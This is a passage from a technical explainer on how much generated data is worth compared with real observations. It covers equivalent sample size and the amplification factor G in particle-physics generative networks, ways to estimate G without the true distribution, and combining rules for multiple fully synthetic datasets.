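As in the interval example, an amplified sample can still improve the estimate from an estimator that does not make full use of the data. In a regression example from Axelrod and colleagues, the goal is to estimate how much of the variance in an outcome a linear function of d inputs cannot explain. The standard estimator fits the function by least squares, adds up the squared errors and divides by n − d. It is unbiased, but it varies a lot when n is only slightly larger than d.

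Their amplifier adds two points whose outcomes equal the fitted function's predictions plus a little noise. Applying the standard estimator to all n + 2 points lowers its mean squared error. The new points lie so close to the fitted function that they barely change the sum of squared errors, but they raise the divisor to n − d + 2. For normally distributed errors, that divisor gives the lowest mean squared error. If n − d is 10, the mean squared error falls by about a sixth. The analyst could get the same benefit by changing the divisor without adding data.

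A simulation in the 2024 paper shows that a larger sample can improve an estimate without passing for real. It uses 50 observations from a 100-dimensional normal distribution with known covariance to estimate the average squared length of an observation, which is 101. The usual estimate has a mean squared error of about 4.1. Adding six generated points, the most that would pass at a distance of 1/3, lowers the error to about 3.7. Doubling the sample lowers it to about 3.1, although a verifier would easily recognise that the larger sample isn't real. With unlimited generated data, the error rises to about 4.2 because the extra points reduce the variance but add bias. Using the known covariance to correct that bias directly would lower the error to 0.16.

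Feldman and colleagues use amplification for a harder problem, estimating the probability of an event that the analyst chose after seeing the data, such as a mistake by a classifier trained on that data. A classifier that has memorised its training examples makes no mistakes on them, so its error rate there is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. When the rule for choosing the event is known but can be arbitrary, the only general solution had been to learn the whole distribution, which takes a number of observations proportional to the number of categories k. They show that about √k observations are enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

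Their algorithm adds a copy, shuffles the data and sets the last point aside. It applies the analyst's rule to the remaining points to choose a new event, then uses that last point to correct an estimate of the distribution. After repeating this along a chain of amplified samples, it uses the corrected estimate to calculate the probability of the event chosen from the real data. It doesn't test that event on amplified points because they would only repeat the training examples. The guarantee covers only the mean squared error, and making the chance of a large error very small can still take as many observations as learning the distribution.

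## How many real observations a generated sample is worth

A verifier who knows the true distribution will reject most large generated samples, but an analyst who wants a particular estimate can still use them. The analyst needs to know how many real observations would give an equally accurate estimate. Physicists have measured this number for several generators, and their results range from a tiny fraction of the training set to many thousands of times its size. Much of the difference comes from how they measured the error.

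### Equivalent sample size

Diefenbacher and colleagues give a definition that works with any error measure. Write R(m) for the average error of m real observations, and E(n) for the average error of an unlimited generated sample from a model trained on n real observations. The equivalent sample size is the value of m at which the two errors are equal:

R(n_equiv) = E(n).

The amplification factor G is n_equiv divided by n.

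For an average squared error, R(m) is usually a constant divided by m. G is then R(n)/E(n), the error of the training data divided by the error of the model. Because these errors are squared, a model that is typically half as far from the truth as the training data has a G of 4.

A finite generated sample is worth less than n_equiv. Its generation noise is about as large as the sampling error of N real observations, and it comes on top of the model error. N generated observations are therefore worth about

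1/(1/N + 1/n_equiv)

real ones. If n_equiv is 500, the first 100 generated observations are worth 83 real ones, 1,000 are worth 333, and 10,000 are worth 476.

A value of G means little without its error measure, because the same generator can have a high G by one measure and a low G by another. Bahl and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points scattered around a ring and compared its output with a large set of further real points, leaving out the smallest and largest radii. G was 3.8 when they compared only the points' distances from the centre, but 0.05 when they used a test that responds to any difference between the two distributions.

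### Why particle physicists ask

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva compare the collisions they record with simulated ones. They simulate the collision first, then the sprays of particles it produces, and then the particles' passage through the detector. The detector stage takes a comparatively large amount of computing, because the program has to follow each particle's interactions with matter. Butter and colleagues expected an upgrade of the collider to produce more than 25 times as much data as its previous run. More recorded data require more simulated data, and physicists predict that the simulations will exceed their computing budgets.

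This is why they want to run the slow program only for a small training set and generate the rest with a network. Here, the "real" observations are themselves simulated by the slow program, which physicists trust. The truth is the distribution that this program would produce in an unlimited run.

The plan makes sense only if G is above 1 for the quantities that matter. Otherwise, as Diefenbacher and colleagues point out, the training set would be more precise than any amount of generated data. Physicists began using generative networks before they had a general answer. *Calomplification* (Bieringer, Butter and colleagues, 2022) reports that ATLAS, one of the collider's large experiments, had already added them to its simulation software and planned to generate over a billion events with them. The software contained 300 networks. At the highest energies, ATLAS simulated only 1,000 events for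 training, though the networks also learned from tens of thousands of events at lower energies.

### The first measurements

Butter and colleagues began with the two-humped distribution and its 100 training points. They divided the axis into k bins, each with the same true probability, 1/k. If x_j is the share of a dataset that falls in bin j, the quantile error is

(1/k) Σ (x_j − 1/k)²,

where the sum runs over all k bins. For n real observations, its average is (k − 1)/(k²n). With 100 observations and ten bins, this is 0.0009. A bin that should hold 10 percent of the data is then typically off by 3 percentage points.

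The network had two competing parts, a generator that produced points and a discriminator whose task was to distinguish them from the training data. To prevent mode collapse, the discriminator also received the distances between each point and the others in its batch, which would reveal a missing hump. One training run took about an hour on a graphics processor.

As a benchmark, they fitted the correct formula, which has five unknown parameters (the centres and widths of the two humps and their relative height), to the same 100 points. They did not expect a network to beat this fit, because the fit has a much stronger inductive bias. To see how much the results varied, they repeated the fit and the network training on each of 100 independent samples.

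The fit was worth about 300 real points with 10 bins, 500 with 20 bins and almost 1,000 with 50 bins. The network's 10,000 generated points were worth about 150 real ones with 10 bins (a G of about 1.5) and about 500 with 50 bins (a G of about 5).

A reviewer worried that such a small training sample might have biased the results. Butter and colleagues replied that they had repeated the exercise many times and seen no common bias in the fit. They also tried larger training samples and found a similar but smaller gain. They chose a distribution with two humps because a network can learn a shape close to a normal distribution too easily, and the gap between the humps made the task harder.

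The next test used 100 training points scattered around a ring in two dimensions. With ten bins, G was about 4 for the distance from the centre but below 2 for the angle. The true distribution of the angle is flat, but the network worked with horizontal and vertical coordinates and had to learn this from the data. A model with circular symmetry built in would have had no error in the angle, and its G for the angle would have been infinite. With 49 bins that divided the ring by both distance and angle, G was slightly above 3.

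The last test used 500 training points from a spherical shell in five dimensions. For each coordinate on its own, G was between about 1.3 and a little over 2. It rose to nearly 4 when every coordinate was divided into three parts, giving 3⁵ = 243 bins. With six parts per coordinate, or 7,776 bins, G reached about 25, but this took more than 100,000 generated points.

A G of 25 makes the generated data equivalent to only 12,500 real points, or fewer than two per bin. With that many real points, the estimated probability of a bin is typically off by about 80 percent of its true value, compared with nearly four times the true value for the 500 training points, which leave more than 7,000 of the bins empty. The network therefore described the shell much better than the training histogram, which was almost useless at this resolution, but its description was still rough.

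### Why the gain grows with the number of bins

In these experiments, G rose with the number of bins for both the fit and the networks. Butter and colleagues reported this rise but did not derive a formula for it. Standard large-sample theory gives one if the model has the right form and p fitted parameters.

It helps to express the error in each bin as a fraction of the bin's true probability, 1/k. The average squared relative error across the bins is k² times the quantile error. For n real observations, it averages

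(k − 1)/n.

This grows with k because each bin holds fewer observations.

Suppose the analyst fits the model's parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. Let δ be the vector of errors in the fitted parameters. When these errors are small, the average squared relative error across the bins is δᵀJ_bin δ, where J_bin is the Fisher information about the parameters in one observation when the analyst knows only its bin.

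The fit itself uses the exact values of the observations. If J_full is the Fisher information in one exact value, the covariance matrix of δ is approximately J_full⁻¹/n for large n. The average squared relative error of the model is then

tr(J_bin J_full⁻¹)/n,

where tr stands for the trace, which equals the sum of the matrix's p eigenvalues. Knowing the bin cannot reveal more about the parameters than knowing the exact value, so none of the eigenvalues is above 1 and the trace is at most p. Dividing the error of the real data by the error of the model gives

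G = (k − 1)/tr(J_bin J_full⁻¹) ≥ (k − 1)/p.

A histogram estimates k − 1 separate probabilities from the data (the last one follows from the others), whereas the model estimates only p parameters. Finer bins preserve more of the information in the exact values, so as the bins become finer, the trace approaches p and G approaches (k − 1)/p.

For the two-humped distribution and its five-parameter fit, the trace works out at 3.7, 4.3 and 4.7 for the three sets of bins.

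| Bins | Lower limit, (k − 1)/5 | G from the full formula | G measured for the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | about 3 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 4.4 | about 5 |
| 50 | 9.8 | 10.4 | almost 10 |

The agreement is good for a large-sample formula applied to 100 points, especially since the measured values are rounded. The formula also reproduces the earlier result that G is π/2, or about 1.57, for two bins that meet at zero and a normal distribution whose mean is the only fitted parameter.

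The relative error of the fitted model is about √(p/n), which hardly depends on the bins. With five parameters (p) and 100 observations (n), it is 22 percent. Using 5,000 bins instead of 50 would raise G from about 10 to about 1,000 by making the histogram worse, without making the fitted curve any more accurate.

The network's G values, 1.5 with 10 bins and 5 with 50 bins, are what the formula would give for a model with roughly 6 to 10 fitted parameters, although the generator had about 650,000 adjustable weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to G, which depends on how much the trained network's output varies from one training sample to another and how far it is from the truth on average.

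Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*, found the same proportional growth in a different kind of network. They trained a small flow-based model on 10,000 points from a ring with a sharp inner edge, and estimated G from the model's own uncertainty. For their better-calibrated version, G passed 1 at around 100 bins and then rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of bins, exceeding 100 on very fine grids. The slope was 0.012 per bin, which the formula would give for about 80 fitted parameters, although the model had 2,498 weights.

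This growth depends on the model having the right form. Very fine bins can also show details of the true distribution that cannot be learned from the training data, and a smooth model will miss those details.

Model bias changes the result in another way. If b is the typical relative error that would remain with unlimited training data, the equivalent sample size becomes roughly

n_equiv = (k − 1)/(p/n + b²).

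n_equiv cannot exceed (k − 1)/b², however large n gets. Suppose there are 50 bins and five parameters, and b is 5 percent. Trained on 100 observations, the model is worth about 930 real ones, so G is 9.3. With 10,000 training observations, it is worth about 16,000, and G is 1.6. With a million, it is worth just under 20,000, so G is only 0.02 and the real data give a much better estimate.

This may partly explain why Butter and colleagues saw smaller gains with larger training samples. Diefenbacher and colleagues also expect such a ceiling when the truth is too complex for the network, and say that changing the architecture could raise it. They add that nobody has yet separated its effect on G from that of limited training data.

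### Particle showers in a calorimeter

Bieringer and colleagues repeated the test on a realistic problem, the showers of secondary particles that photons set off in a calorimeter. A calorimeter is the part of a detector that absorbs particles and measures their energy, and each shower deposits energy in many of its small cells. The team used Geant4, the standard simulation program, to produce 268,000 showers from photons of the same energy in a calorimeter planned for a future collider. They then reduced each shower to a 10-by-10-pixel image so that a network could learn from a small training set.

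The researchers trained three networks on each of five sets of 1,000 showers to see how much the results depended on the training set. Another 218,000 showers stood in for the true distribution, and the rest provided real samples of different sizes for comparison. For each training set, the researchers generated a million showers, a third from each of its three networks.

They compared the total energy of a shower, the energy of its brightest pixel, the energies of individual pixels and the position of its centre in two directions. They again used bins of equal probability, but measured the error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, log 2, for distributions that do not overlap. For small differences the divergence is proportional to the squared relative error, so the reasoning about the number of bins still applies.

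With only a few bins, the million generated showers were about as accurate as the 1,000 training showers for most quantities, and real samples of 5,000 or more were more accurate. Using few bins mainly tests overall features such as the mean and the spread. As with the patients' average age, generated samples did not improve on the training data for these features.

With many bins, the generated showers were as accurate as up to 50,000 real ones for the total energy, the brightest pixel and the individual pixels. The gain was smaller for the position of the centre, but G was still above 10. When two or more quantities were binned together to test their correlations, G exceeded 50.

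These values apply to very fine detail. Bieringer and colleagues disregarded comparisons that left a sample with fewer than about ten showers per bin, which allows up to 5,000 bins for a sample of 50,000. With 5,000 bins, 1,000 training showers would leave at least four fifths empty. The network was also visibly biased, generating too few pixels with very low energy. The team excluded pixels below 5 megaelectronvolts when comparing individual pixel energies and noted that earlier work had corrected a similar fault with an additional network.

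Two traditional density estimators were fitted to the same 1,000 showers to test whether a simpler method could give the same gain. They were a histogram with an optimised number of bins and a kernel density estimator, which spreads each observation out much as the smoothed bootstrap does. Both matched the network when the comparison used two to four bins. They were less accurate for fine detail, even though they only had to describe one or a few summary quantities while the network had to produce whole images. Smoothing each quantity separately therefore does not account for all of the network's advantage.

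For coarse features, more real data helped more than a better method did. The traditional estimators fitted to 5,000 showers described these features better than the network trained on 1,000 showers.

### Newer generators

Networks have improved greatly since 2020, but physicists now also compare them with much larger training sets. Bahl and colleagues trained three networks on about 500,000 top-quark events, and over the whole distribution, the generated samples were worth far fewer real events than that. Their table gives a G of 0.0004 for the standard network and between 0.01 and 0.05 for the two with Lorentz symmetry. Their text gives higher approximate values of 0.01 and 0.1.

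Generators with such values can still produce events that look close to real ones. The test computes a score for each event and finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores in two datasets. A G of 0.03 corresponds to about 15,000 real events, and a sample of that size typically differs from the truth by about 0.7 percentage points. For 500,000 events the typical gap is only 0.12 points, so even a small bias can make a generated sample worth far fewer real events than the training data contains.

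Generated samples can more easily improve on the training data in regions where those data are sparse. Bahl and colleagues looked at pairs of top quarks with a combined mass between 2 and 2.2 teraelectronvolts. Only about 400 of the 500,000 training events fall in this range, and the typical gap for 400 events is more than 4 percentage points. Measured against a large set of held-out events, G in this region was 1.7 for the better of the two symmetric networks, 0.9 for the other and 0.06 for the standard network.

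A generator can also fail where data are scarce. Bahl and colleagues tested another network on a ring-shaped distribution. For the outermost 5 percent of points, G was below 1 in two dimensions and close to zero in four. The network had not learned the correct shape of the tail, and there were too few real points there to correct the error.

The largest values so far come from networks with a narrower task. In *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo*, Bahl, Plehn and Revelli (2026) studied collisions that produce a Z boson, a heavy, short-lived particle, together with one to four gluons. Physicists can calculate the relative probability of each outcome from theory, but the calculation is slow for complicated collisions. Their network replaces only this step of the simulation.

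The network was trained on up to a million events and evaluated on the rare collisions in which the Z boson has very high sideways momentum. In the simplest case, with one gluon, only three training events fell in the chosen range. The network estimated the total probability of that range as accurately as 60,000 real events in it would, so G, the ratio of the two numbers, was 20,000. By a stricter measure, which also responds to differences within the range, the network was worth 8,000 real events and G was about 2,700.

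With two gluons, the two measures were much further apart. The network was worth 660,000 events by the first measure and 110 by the second. Since four training events fell in the range, G was 165,000 or 28, depending only on the measure.

Bahl, Plehn and Revelli attribute the large gains to the simplicity of the task. A full generator has to learn the theoretical probabilities together with several other parts of the simulation, and the hardest part limits its accuracy. Their network only has to learn one smooth function. It also gets more information from each training event, because the training data include the function's exact value at every point, whereas a full generator gets only the points and has to infer the probabilities from how densely they lie. The network could therefore learn about the rare collisions from the many events elsewhere, so counting only the three or four training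 events in the range understates the information available to it.

The smaller training sets, of 10,000 and 100,000 events, contained no events in these ranges. G would be infinite for the networks trained on them, because it would involve dividing by zero, even though these networks were no better than the one trained on a million events. For regions this sparse, n_equiv is more informative than G.

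## Estimating the gain when the true distribution is unknown

To measure G in these experiments, physicists needed either the true distribution or a large independent sample from it. Someone who uses a generator to save on simulation has neither. Konstantin Matchev, Alexander Roman and Prasanth Shyamsundar base an objection on this in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*. They accept that generated data can improve an analysis that makes poor use of the real data. But they argue that physicists benefit only if they can report a smaller uncertainty, and that they cannot put a valid error bar on the result without knowing G in advance.

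### A gain that is known in advance

Their example of a usable gain is contrived. An analysis receives n simulated events and throws away a random half. A perfectly trained network can learn from all n events and generate so many new ones that losing half of them makes no difference. The result is about as accurate as one based on n real events. Without the network, the analysis would need 2n real events to match it, so G is 2. Physicists can rely on this gain because they know exactly how the analysis wastes data.

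Physicists rarely know the true distribution in a realistic analysis. For a histogram of real events, a standard formula gives the chance variation in each bin. No such formula exists for generated events, because the model error can't be calculated from the number of events. Comparing them with further real events would reveal the error, but confirming a G of 10 this way takes an independent sample roughly ten times as large as the training set, and a physicist who had that sample would not need the generator. Matchev and colleagues add that nobody had shown that a G measured with 500 training events also holds for 10,000. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because model bias puts a ceiling on n_equiv.

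Their wider argument is that generated data cannot improve on the best analysis of the real data. It applies when a network replaces the whole simulation and the analyst can use any method. They illustrate it with the mass of the top quark. Suppose physicists set the mass to 173 gigaelectronvolts in a simulation, and the simulated events fit a mass of 175 equally well. A network trained on these events will reproduce the ambiguity, however many events it generates.

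They also reject the usual explanation of the gain, which is that true distributions are smooth and networks smooth out accidental bumps. A histogram becomes smoother as real events accumulate because it approaches the truth. Artificial smoothing produces one of many smooth curves that fit the data, with no guarantee that it is closer to the truth than the others. That is correct, but smoothing can still lower the average error across datasets when the assumption behind it is roughly true, as with the smoothed bootstrap. Their more practical point is that many physics analyses already interpolate between simulated events. If such an analysis used generated events, it would interpolate from an interpolation and either gain nothing or report too small an error.

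The objection does not apply to several uses. A network may replace only the detector stage of a simulation. Physicists may have simulated many collisions but run only some of them through the slow detector program. A network trained on those can process the others, which contain real information that most analyses could not otherwise use. A network can also learn from other processes or from calibration data, which add outside information. Matchev and colleagues also exempt networks that learn from exact theoretical probabilities instead of from events. Bahl, Plehn and Revelli later used such a network and found values of G in the thousands.

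To demonstrate a gain convincingly, they wrote, the makers of a network that replaces the whole simulation would have to state an error bar for the generated data without using the true distribution, show that this error bar is not too small, and show that it is smaller than the one for the training data alone. They knew of no study that had done all three.

### The spread among several networks

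Bahl and colleagues developed two methods for predicting G without a large independent sample. The first, which they call averaging, estimates how accurately the generator reproduces the probability p of a region of the data, such as a range of masses.

The method needs several versions of the generator. These can be an ensemble, meaning networks of the same design from separate training runs, or they can come from a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights. Each draw from those ranges gives a slightly different generator. Every version then generates N events, and the analyst records the share that falls in the region. These shares differ for two reasons, so

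variance of the shares = model variance + p(1 − p)/N.

The last term is the generation noise, which the analyst can calculate and subtract. If the model variance is a fair estimate of the squared model error, the equivalent sample size follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

n_equiv = p(1 − p) / model variance.

Suppose a region holds 5 percent of the events, and several networks trained on 1,000 events generate 100,000 each. If the share of generated events in the region has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across the networks, its variance is 0.000025. Generation noise accounts for only about 0.0000005 of this. This gives an n_equiv of about 1,900 and a G of 1.9. The calculation uses no real events beyond the training set.

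The estimate of G depends on the region. For the whole space, every network gives a share of exactly 1, so the calculation is meaningless. The analyst can divide the space into regions and add up the variances of their shares. Bahl and colleagues warn that a very small training set can make the uncertainty estimate unreliable and the estimate of G too high.

They tested the method with a Bayesian network on ring-shaped distributions in two and four dimensions, divided by radius into 20 bands of equal probability. For the second band from the inside, the estimated gains of 2.6 in two dimensions and 1.9 in four agreed well with the true values. They then combined all the bands except the innermost and the outermost. In two dimensions, the estimate of about 7 was reasonably close to the true value. In four dimensions, the estimate was 2.8 and the true value 1.3, so the predicted error was about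 a third too small. The method also correctly predicted the network's failure in the outermost band.

### Scores from a classifier

The second method, which Bahl and colleagues call differential, looks for any difference between generated and real events. The analyst trains a classifier to distinguish generated events from the training data. The classifier's score for an event estimates how many times more common such events are in one dataset than in the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the most powerful single quantity for telling two distributions apart.

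The analyst then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores in the two datasets. For two large samples of sizes m and n from the same distribution, theory gives its average as

0.87 √(1/m + 1/n),

where 0.87 is √(π/2) × ln 2. The formula replaces the larger real samples that the analyst does not have. If D is the distance between the n training events and a very large generated sample, then n_equiv is the value of m at which the formula gives D:

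n_equiv = 1 / (D²/0.87² − 1/n).

This works poorly when G is large. With 1,000 training events, the formula gives an average distance of 3.9 percentage points when G is 1, 2.9 when G is 10, and 2.7 when G is infinite. Chance alone typically shifts a single measurement by about 0.8 points. When the measured distance is below the lowest possible average, Bahl and colleagues record G as infinite, which means only that they detected no model error beyond the sampling noise.

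The comparison also favours the generator, because the network was trained on the same events that now serve as the standard. A network that had memorised its training data would have a distance of zero and an infinite G, even though its output would be exactly as useful as the training data. This may explain a discrepancy for the two-dimensional ring. The G of 3.8 for the points' distances from the centre came from a comparison with a large independent sample, whereas Bahl and colleagues' comparison with the training data gave a G of about 22 according to their text and an infinite one according to their table.

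### Two estimates for top-quark pairs

Bahl and colleagues then applied both methods to their simulated top-quark pairs. They trained the standard transformer and the two networks with Lorentz symmetry, L-GATr and LLoCa, ten times each. For collisions without additional jets, they had 500,000 events for training and another 8 million for checking the results. For collisions with four additional jets, they had about 200,000 events for training and as many for checking. The mass window in the table is again 2 to 2.2 teraelectronvolts.

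| Additional jets | Network | Whole space, classifier | Mass window, classifier | Mass window, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 0.0004 | 0.06 | below 1 |
| None | L-GATr | 0.01 | 0.9 | about 1 or slightly less |
| None | LLoCa | 0.03 | 1.7 | above 1 |
| Four | Standard | 0.008 | 12 | above 1 |
| Four | L-GATr | 0.03 | 10 | about 10 |
| Four | LLoCa | 0.01 | infinite | about 10 |

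The classifier results without additional jets come from a comparison with the 8 million checking events, and those with four jets come from a comparison with the training data. The paper's text again differs from its table in places. For example, the text gives about 5 for the window with four jets.

The window without additional jets comes closest to the demonstration that Matchev and colleagues asked for. The averaging method's predictions, made from the ensemble alone, matched the true errors almost perfectly for the standard transformer and L-GATr, and fairly well for LLoCa. LLoCa's error was also smaller than that of the training data, but confirming this took a checking sample 16 times as large as the training set.

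The four-jet estimate could not be confirmed this way. Only about 40 of the 200,000 training events fall in the window, and the checking sample is no larger, so it gives the window's probability only to within about 15 percent. The averaging estimate of 10 is also uncertain because it is based on the spread of only ten networks. If the networks' shares are normally distributed, the 95 percent range for G is about 3 to 21, even if the networks have no error in common.

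The classifier results for this window are even weaker evidence. With 40 real events for comparison, the average distance would be about 19 percentage points if G were 1 and 14 if G were infinite, but chance shifts a measurement by about 4 points. The results therefore cannot distinguish between G values of 10, 12 and infinity, and they are only modest evidence that G exceeds 1.

G is again higher in the window because training events are sparse there. For the standard transformer with four jets, a G of 0.008 over the whole space corresponds to about 1,600 real events, while a G of 12 in the window corresponds to only about 480.

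The two methods can give different results even for the same window, because averaging ignores the details of the events inside it. If a generator put the right number of events there but gave the particles the wrong directions, only the classifier would detect the error. The same difference appears in Bahl, Plehn and Revelli's work on Z bosons. For collisions with four gluons, their network was equivalent to 560,000 real events in the chosen range by the averaging measure and 2,000 by the differential one. Averaging is therefore the right choice for an analyst who only wants to count the events in a window, but it is too lenient for one who will use all the details of each event.

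### Errors that all the networks share

The averaging method assumes that the networks differ from one another about as much as they differ from the truth. Suppose that the share one network assigns to a region is

p + s + r,

where s is an error common to all the networks and r is the part specific to this one. The spread among the networks reflects only r, but the average squared error is s² plus the variance of r. In the worked example, a shared error of 0.5 percentage points would leave the estimate of G at 1.9 while lowering its true value to just under 1.

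Model bias can cause such a shared error. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that an unsuitable architecture affects every network in an ensemble in a similar way. Inherited error is also shared if all the networks train on the same data. The normal distribution fitted to 1,000 observations is an extreme case. Repeating the fit on the same data gives the same mean, so an ensemble of such fits has no spread and its estimated G is infinite. The true G for the probability of a value above zero is only 1.57.

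In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) tested how much of the error an ensemble reveals. They studied networks that predict an outcome from an input, not generators, but the errors divide up in the same way. They compared ten networks trained on one simulated dataset with 200 networks trained on 20 independent datasets, ten on each. The ten-network ensemble reflected the randomness of training but not the variation between datasets, so it understated the two combined. Where the true curve was hardest to learn, its networks made similar errors, so the ensemble showed little uncertainty.

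Training each network on a different bootstrap sample captures some of the variation between datasets, but Jiménez and colleagues found that the estimate was still too low in their experiments. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. A lower bound on the error gives an upper bound on G.

The close agreement for top quarks without additional jets suggests that the shared error was small in that window. But this is only one window, and the result for the four-dimensional ring shows that the agreement can be much worse elsewhere.

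### Checking a Bayesian network's error bars

A Bayesian network should in principle do better than a simple ensemble, because its range of plausible weights is also meant to reflect the limited training data. But the width of that range depends on the analyst's choices, so someone has to check the coverage of the network's intervals, meaning the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value. A 90 percent interval should contain it in 90 percent of those studies.

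Bieringer and colleagues ran such a check on the flow-based model they trained on a ring with a sharp inner edge. They fitted a Bayesian network to each of five independent training sets and used each network to build an interval for the probability of every bin. For each bin, they counted how many of the five intervals contained the true value. Five trials give little information about a single bin, so they averaged the results over all the bins.

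Bieringer and colleagues compared two ways of finding the plausible weights. Variational inference approximates the range of each weight with a separate bell curve. A Markov chain moves randomly through combinations of weights that fit the data. Both have a setting that controls the width of the intervals. For each method, they tried four values of this setting and kept the one with the best coverage, which they could identify only because they knew the true distribution.

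With 40,000 bins, the variational network's intervals were too narrow near the sharp edge and slightly too wide further out. These faults cancelled, so the network appeared almost perfectly calibrated on average. It had smoothed the edge, generating too few points just outside the inner radius of 4 and too many between 4.5 and 5, and its intervals did not reflect this smoothing error. The Markov chain's intervals were about right near the edge and slightly too wide elsewhere.

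These faults carried over to the estimates of n_equiv. Bieringer and colleagues checked the estimates by comparing the error of the generated data with that of real samples of the predicted size. For the Markov chain, the two errors agreed once there were more than about 1,000 bins. With fewer bins, both methods overstated their uncertainty and so understated n_equiv. With many bins, the variational network was less accurate than its estimate implied. An overall check of coverage can therefore miss the region where the generator fails.

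Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that a large independent sample for calibration would partly defeat the purpose of fast simulation. They see more promise in applications such as searches for unusual events, where physicists can validate the network against real data in one region and then use it in another. This assumes that the error bars remain correct from one region to the next, and the sharp edge of the ring shows how that can fail.

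Diefenbacher and colleagues, whose 2026 review shares authors with several of these studies, find no method that works best for every application. They also discuss a form of calibration that needs no further real data, in which the analyst generates many datasets from the same model and checks the intervals against those. This cannot detect systematic faults in the training, because every dataset contains them. They conclude that the newer methods do not need large comparison samples but give a less certain G. They leave open whether anyone can determine, before using a generator, the point at which its bias outweighs the statistical gain.

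## Averaging over many generated datasets

An analyst can use an ensemble of generative networks to predict G, and can also compute an estimate from each network's output and average the results. How much averaging helps depends on how the datasets differ. People use "averaging over copies" for at least four operations, which remove different parts of the error.

### Four kinds of copy

The simplest copies are exact duplicates of the real data. Each one gives the same estimate, so averaging them changes nothing.

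An analyst can also fit one model to the real data and draw K datasets from it. These datasets differ only in their random draws, so averaging over them reduces the generation noise but leaves the model error unchanged.

In the variant with randomly drawn parameters, the provider draws new parameters for each dataset from their posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. Abdel-Azim and colleagues describe the output as a mixture over all plausible models. Averaging reduces both the generation noise and the noise from drawing the parameters. The inherited error remains because the posterior centres on whatever values happen to fit the real sample best.

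Finally, the analyst can resample the real data with replacement, as in the bootstrap, and refit the model to each resample before generating from it. Averaging then reduces the noise from resampling, training and generation. The inherited error still remains for most estimates, though unstable methods are an exception.

### The normal mean with K datasets

In the example of the patients' ages, suppose each of the K datasets contains n generated ages. If they all come from one fitted model, the variance formula given earlier for several datasets becomes

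(σ²/n)(1 + 1/K).

With posterior draws, the mean of each model varies around the real average with variance σ²/n (assuming no prior knowledge about the mean), and the generated ages add another σ²/n. Averaging divides both by K:

(σ²/n)(1 + 2/K).

Refitting to bootstrap samples gives nearly the same result, because the average of a bootstrap sample also varies around the real data's average with variance close to σ²/n.

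| Datasets | Variance of the overall average | Standard error, n = 100, K = 1 | Standard error, n = 100, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | σ²/n | 1 year | 1 year |
| One fitted model | (σ²/n)(1 + 1/K) | 1.41 years | 1.05 years |
| Posterior draws | (σ²/n)(1 + 2/K) | 1.73 years | 1.10 years |
| Refits to resampled data | about (σ²/n)(1 + 2/K) | 1.73 years | 1.10 years |

None of these variances falls below σ²/n, however large K is, because every set of copies centres on the average of the same 100 real ages.

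### Duplicates in data cloning

Counting exact duplicates as new observations makes the standard error too small. If 100 ages appear 100 times each, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.1 year instead of 1 year. But the size of this error is known, so an analyst can correct it, and one statistical method relies on that correction.

Subhash Lele, Brian Dennis and Frithjof Lutscher introduced the method, data cloning, in 2007 for ecological models whose likelihood is hard to maximise directly. The analyst repeats the data K times, treats the copies as independent and computes a Bayesian posterior by simulation. As K grows, the prior loses its influence and the posterior concentrates around the maximum-likelihood estimate. The posterior variance is then too small by a factor of K, so the analyst multiplies it by K to get the variance of the estimate.

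Suppose the 100 real ages average 50, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 40 and standard deviation 2. With one copy of the data, the posterior mean is 48. With 100 copies, it is 49.98 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 year. Multiplying this standard deviation by √100 gives 1 year, the correct standard error for 100 ages. The duplicates have almost removed the effect of the prior and made a difficult calculation feasible, but they have added no information about the patients.

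### A rule for the error bar

Generating each dataset from a separate posterior draw of the model's parameters gives a noisier average than generating them all from a single fitted model, but the differences between the datasets let an outside analyst estimate the error they inherit from the model without seeing the real data.

The method comes from work on missing data. *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) describes multiple imputation, in which the analyst fills the gaps in a dataset K times with draws from a predictive model, analyses each completed version and combines the results. Let b be the variance of the K estimates and v the average of their K squared standard errors from the usual formula. Rubin's rule for missing data estimates the total variance as v + (1 + 1/K)b.

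For datasets in which every value is generated, Trivellore Raghunathan, Jerome Reiter and Rubin published a different rule in 2003:

T = (1 + 1/K)b − v.

The sign of v changes because b measures something different for fully generated datasets. Completed versions of one dataset share every observed value, so b reflects only the uncertainty about the missing values. Fully generated datasets share no observations, and *G-formula for causal inference via multiple imputation* (2023) points out that b then includes both the uncertainty about the quantity of interest and the noise from drawing a new sample each time. Subtracting v removes that noise, so b − v estimates the inherited error. The average of K datasets still has some noise, which b/K estimates. T is the sum of b − v and b/K.

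In the example of the ages, b is 2σ²/n on average and v is σ²/n, so

T = (1 + 1/K)(2σ²/n) − σ²/n = (σ²/n)(1 + 2/K),

which is the variance in the table. With ten datasets of 100 ages, T is 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, and the standard error is 1.10 years. The rule for missing data would give 3.2, and confidence intervals about 63 percent too wide.

Bayesian analysts can make a similar mistake. *On Consistent Bayesian Inference from Synthetic Data* (Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela, 2025) shows that inference can fail when the generated dataset is not much larger than the original. Suppose an analyst computes a posterior for the mean age from each of many generated datasets of size N and mixes the posteriors. The mixture has variance σ²/n + 2σ²/N, whereas the posterior from the real data, of size n, has variance σ²/n. The mixture's variance is three times the real-data variance when N equals n, and 20 percent larger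 when N is ten times n.

### When the rule fails

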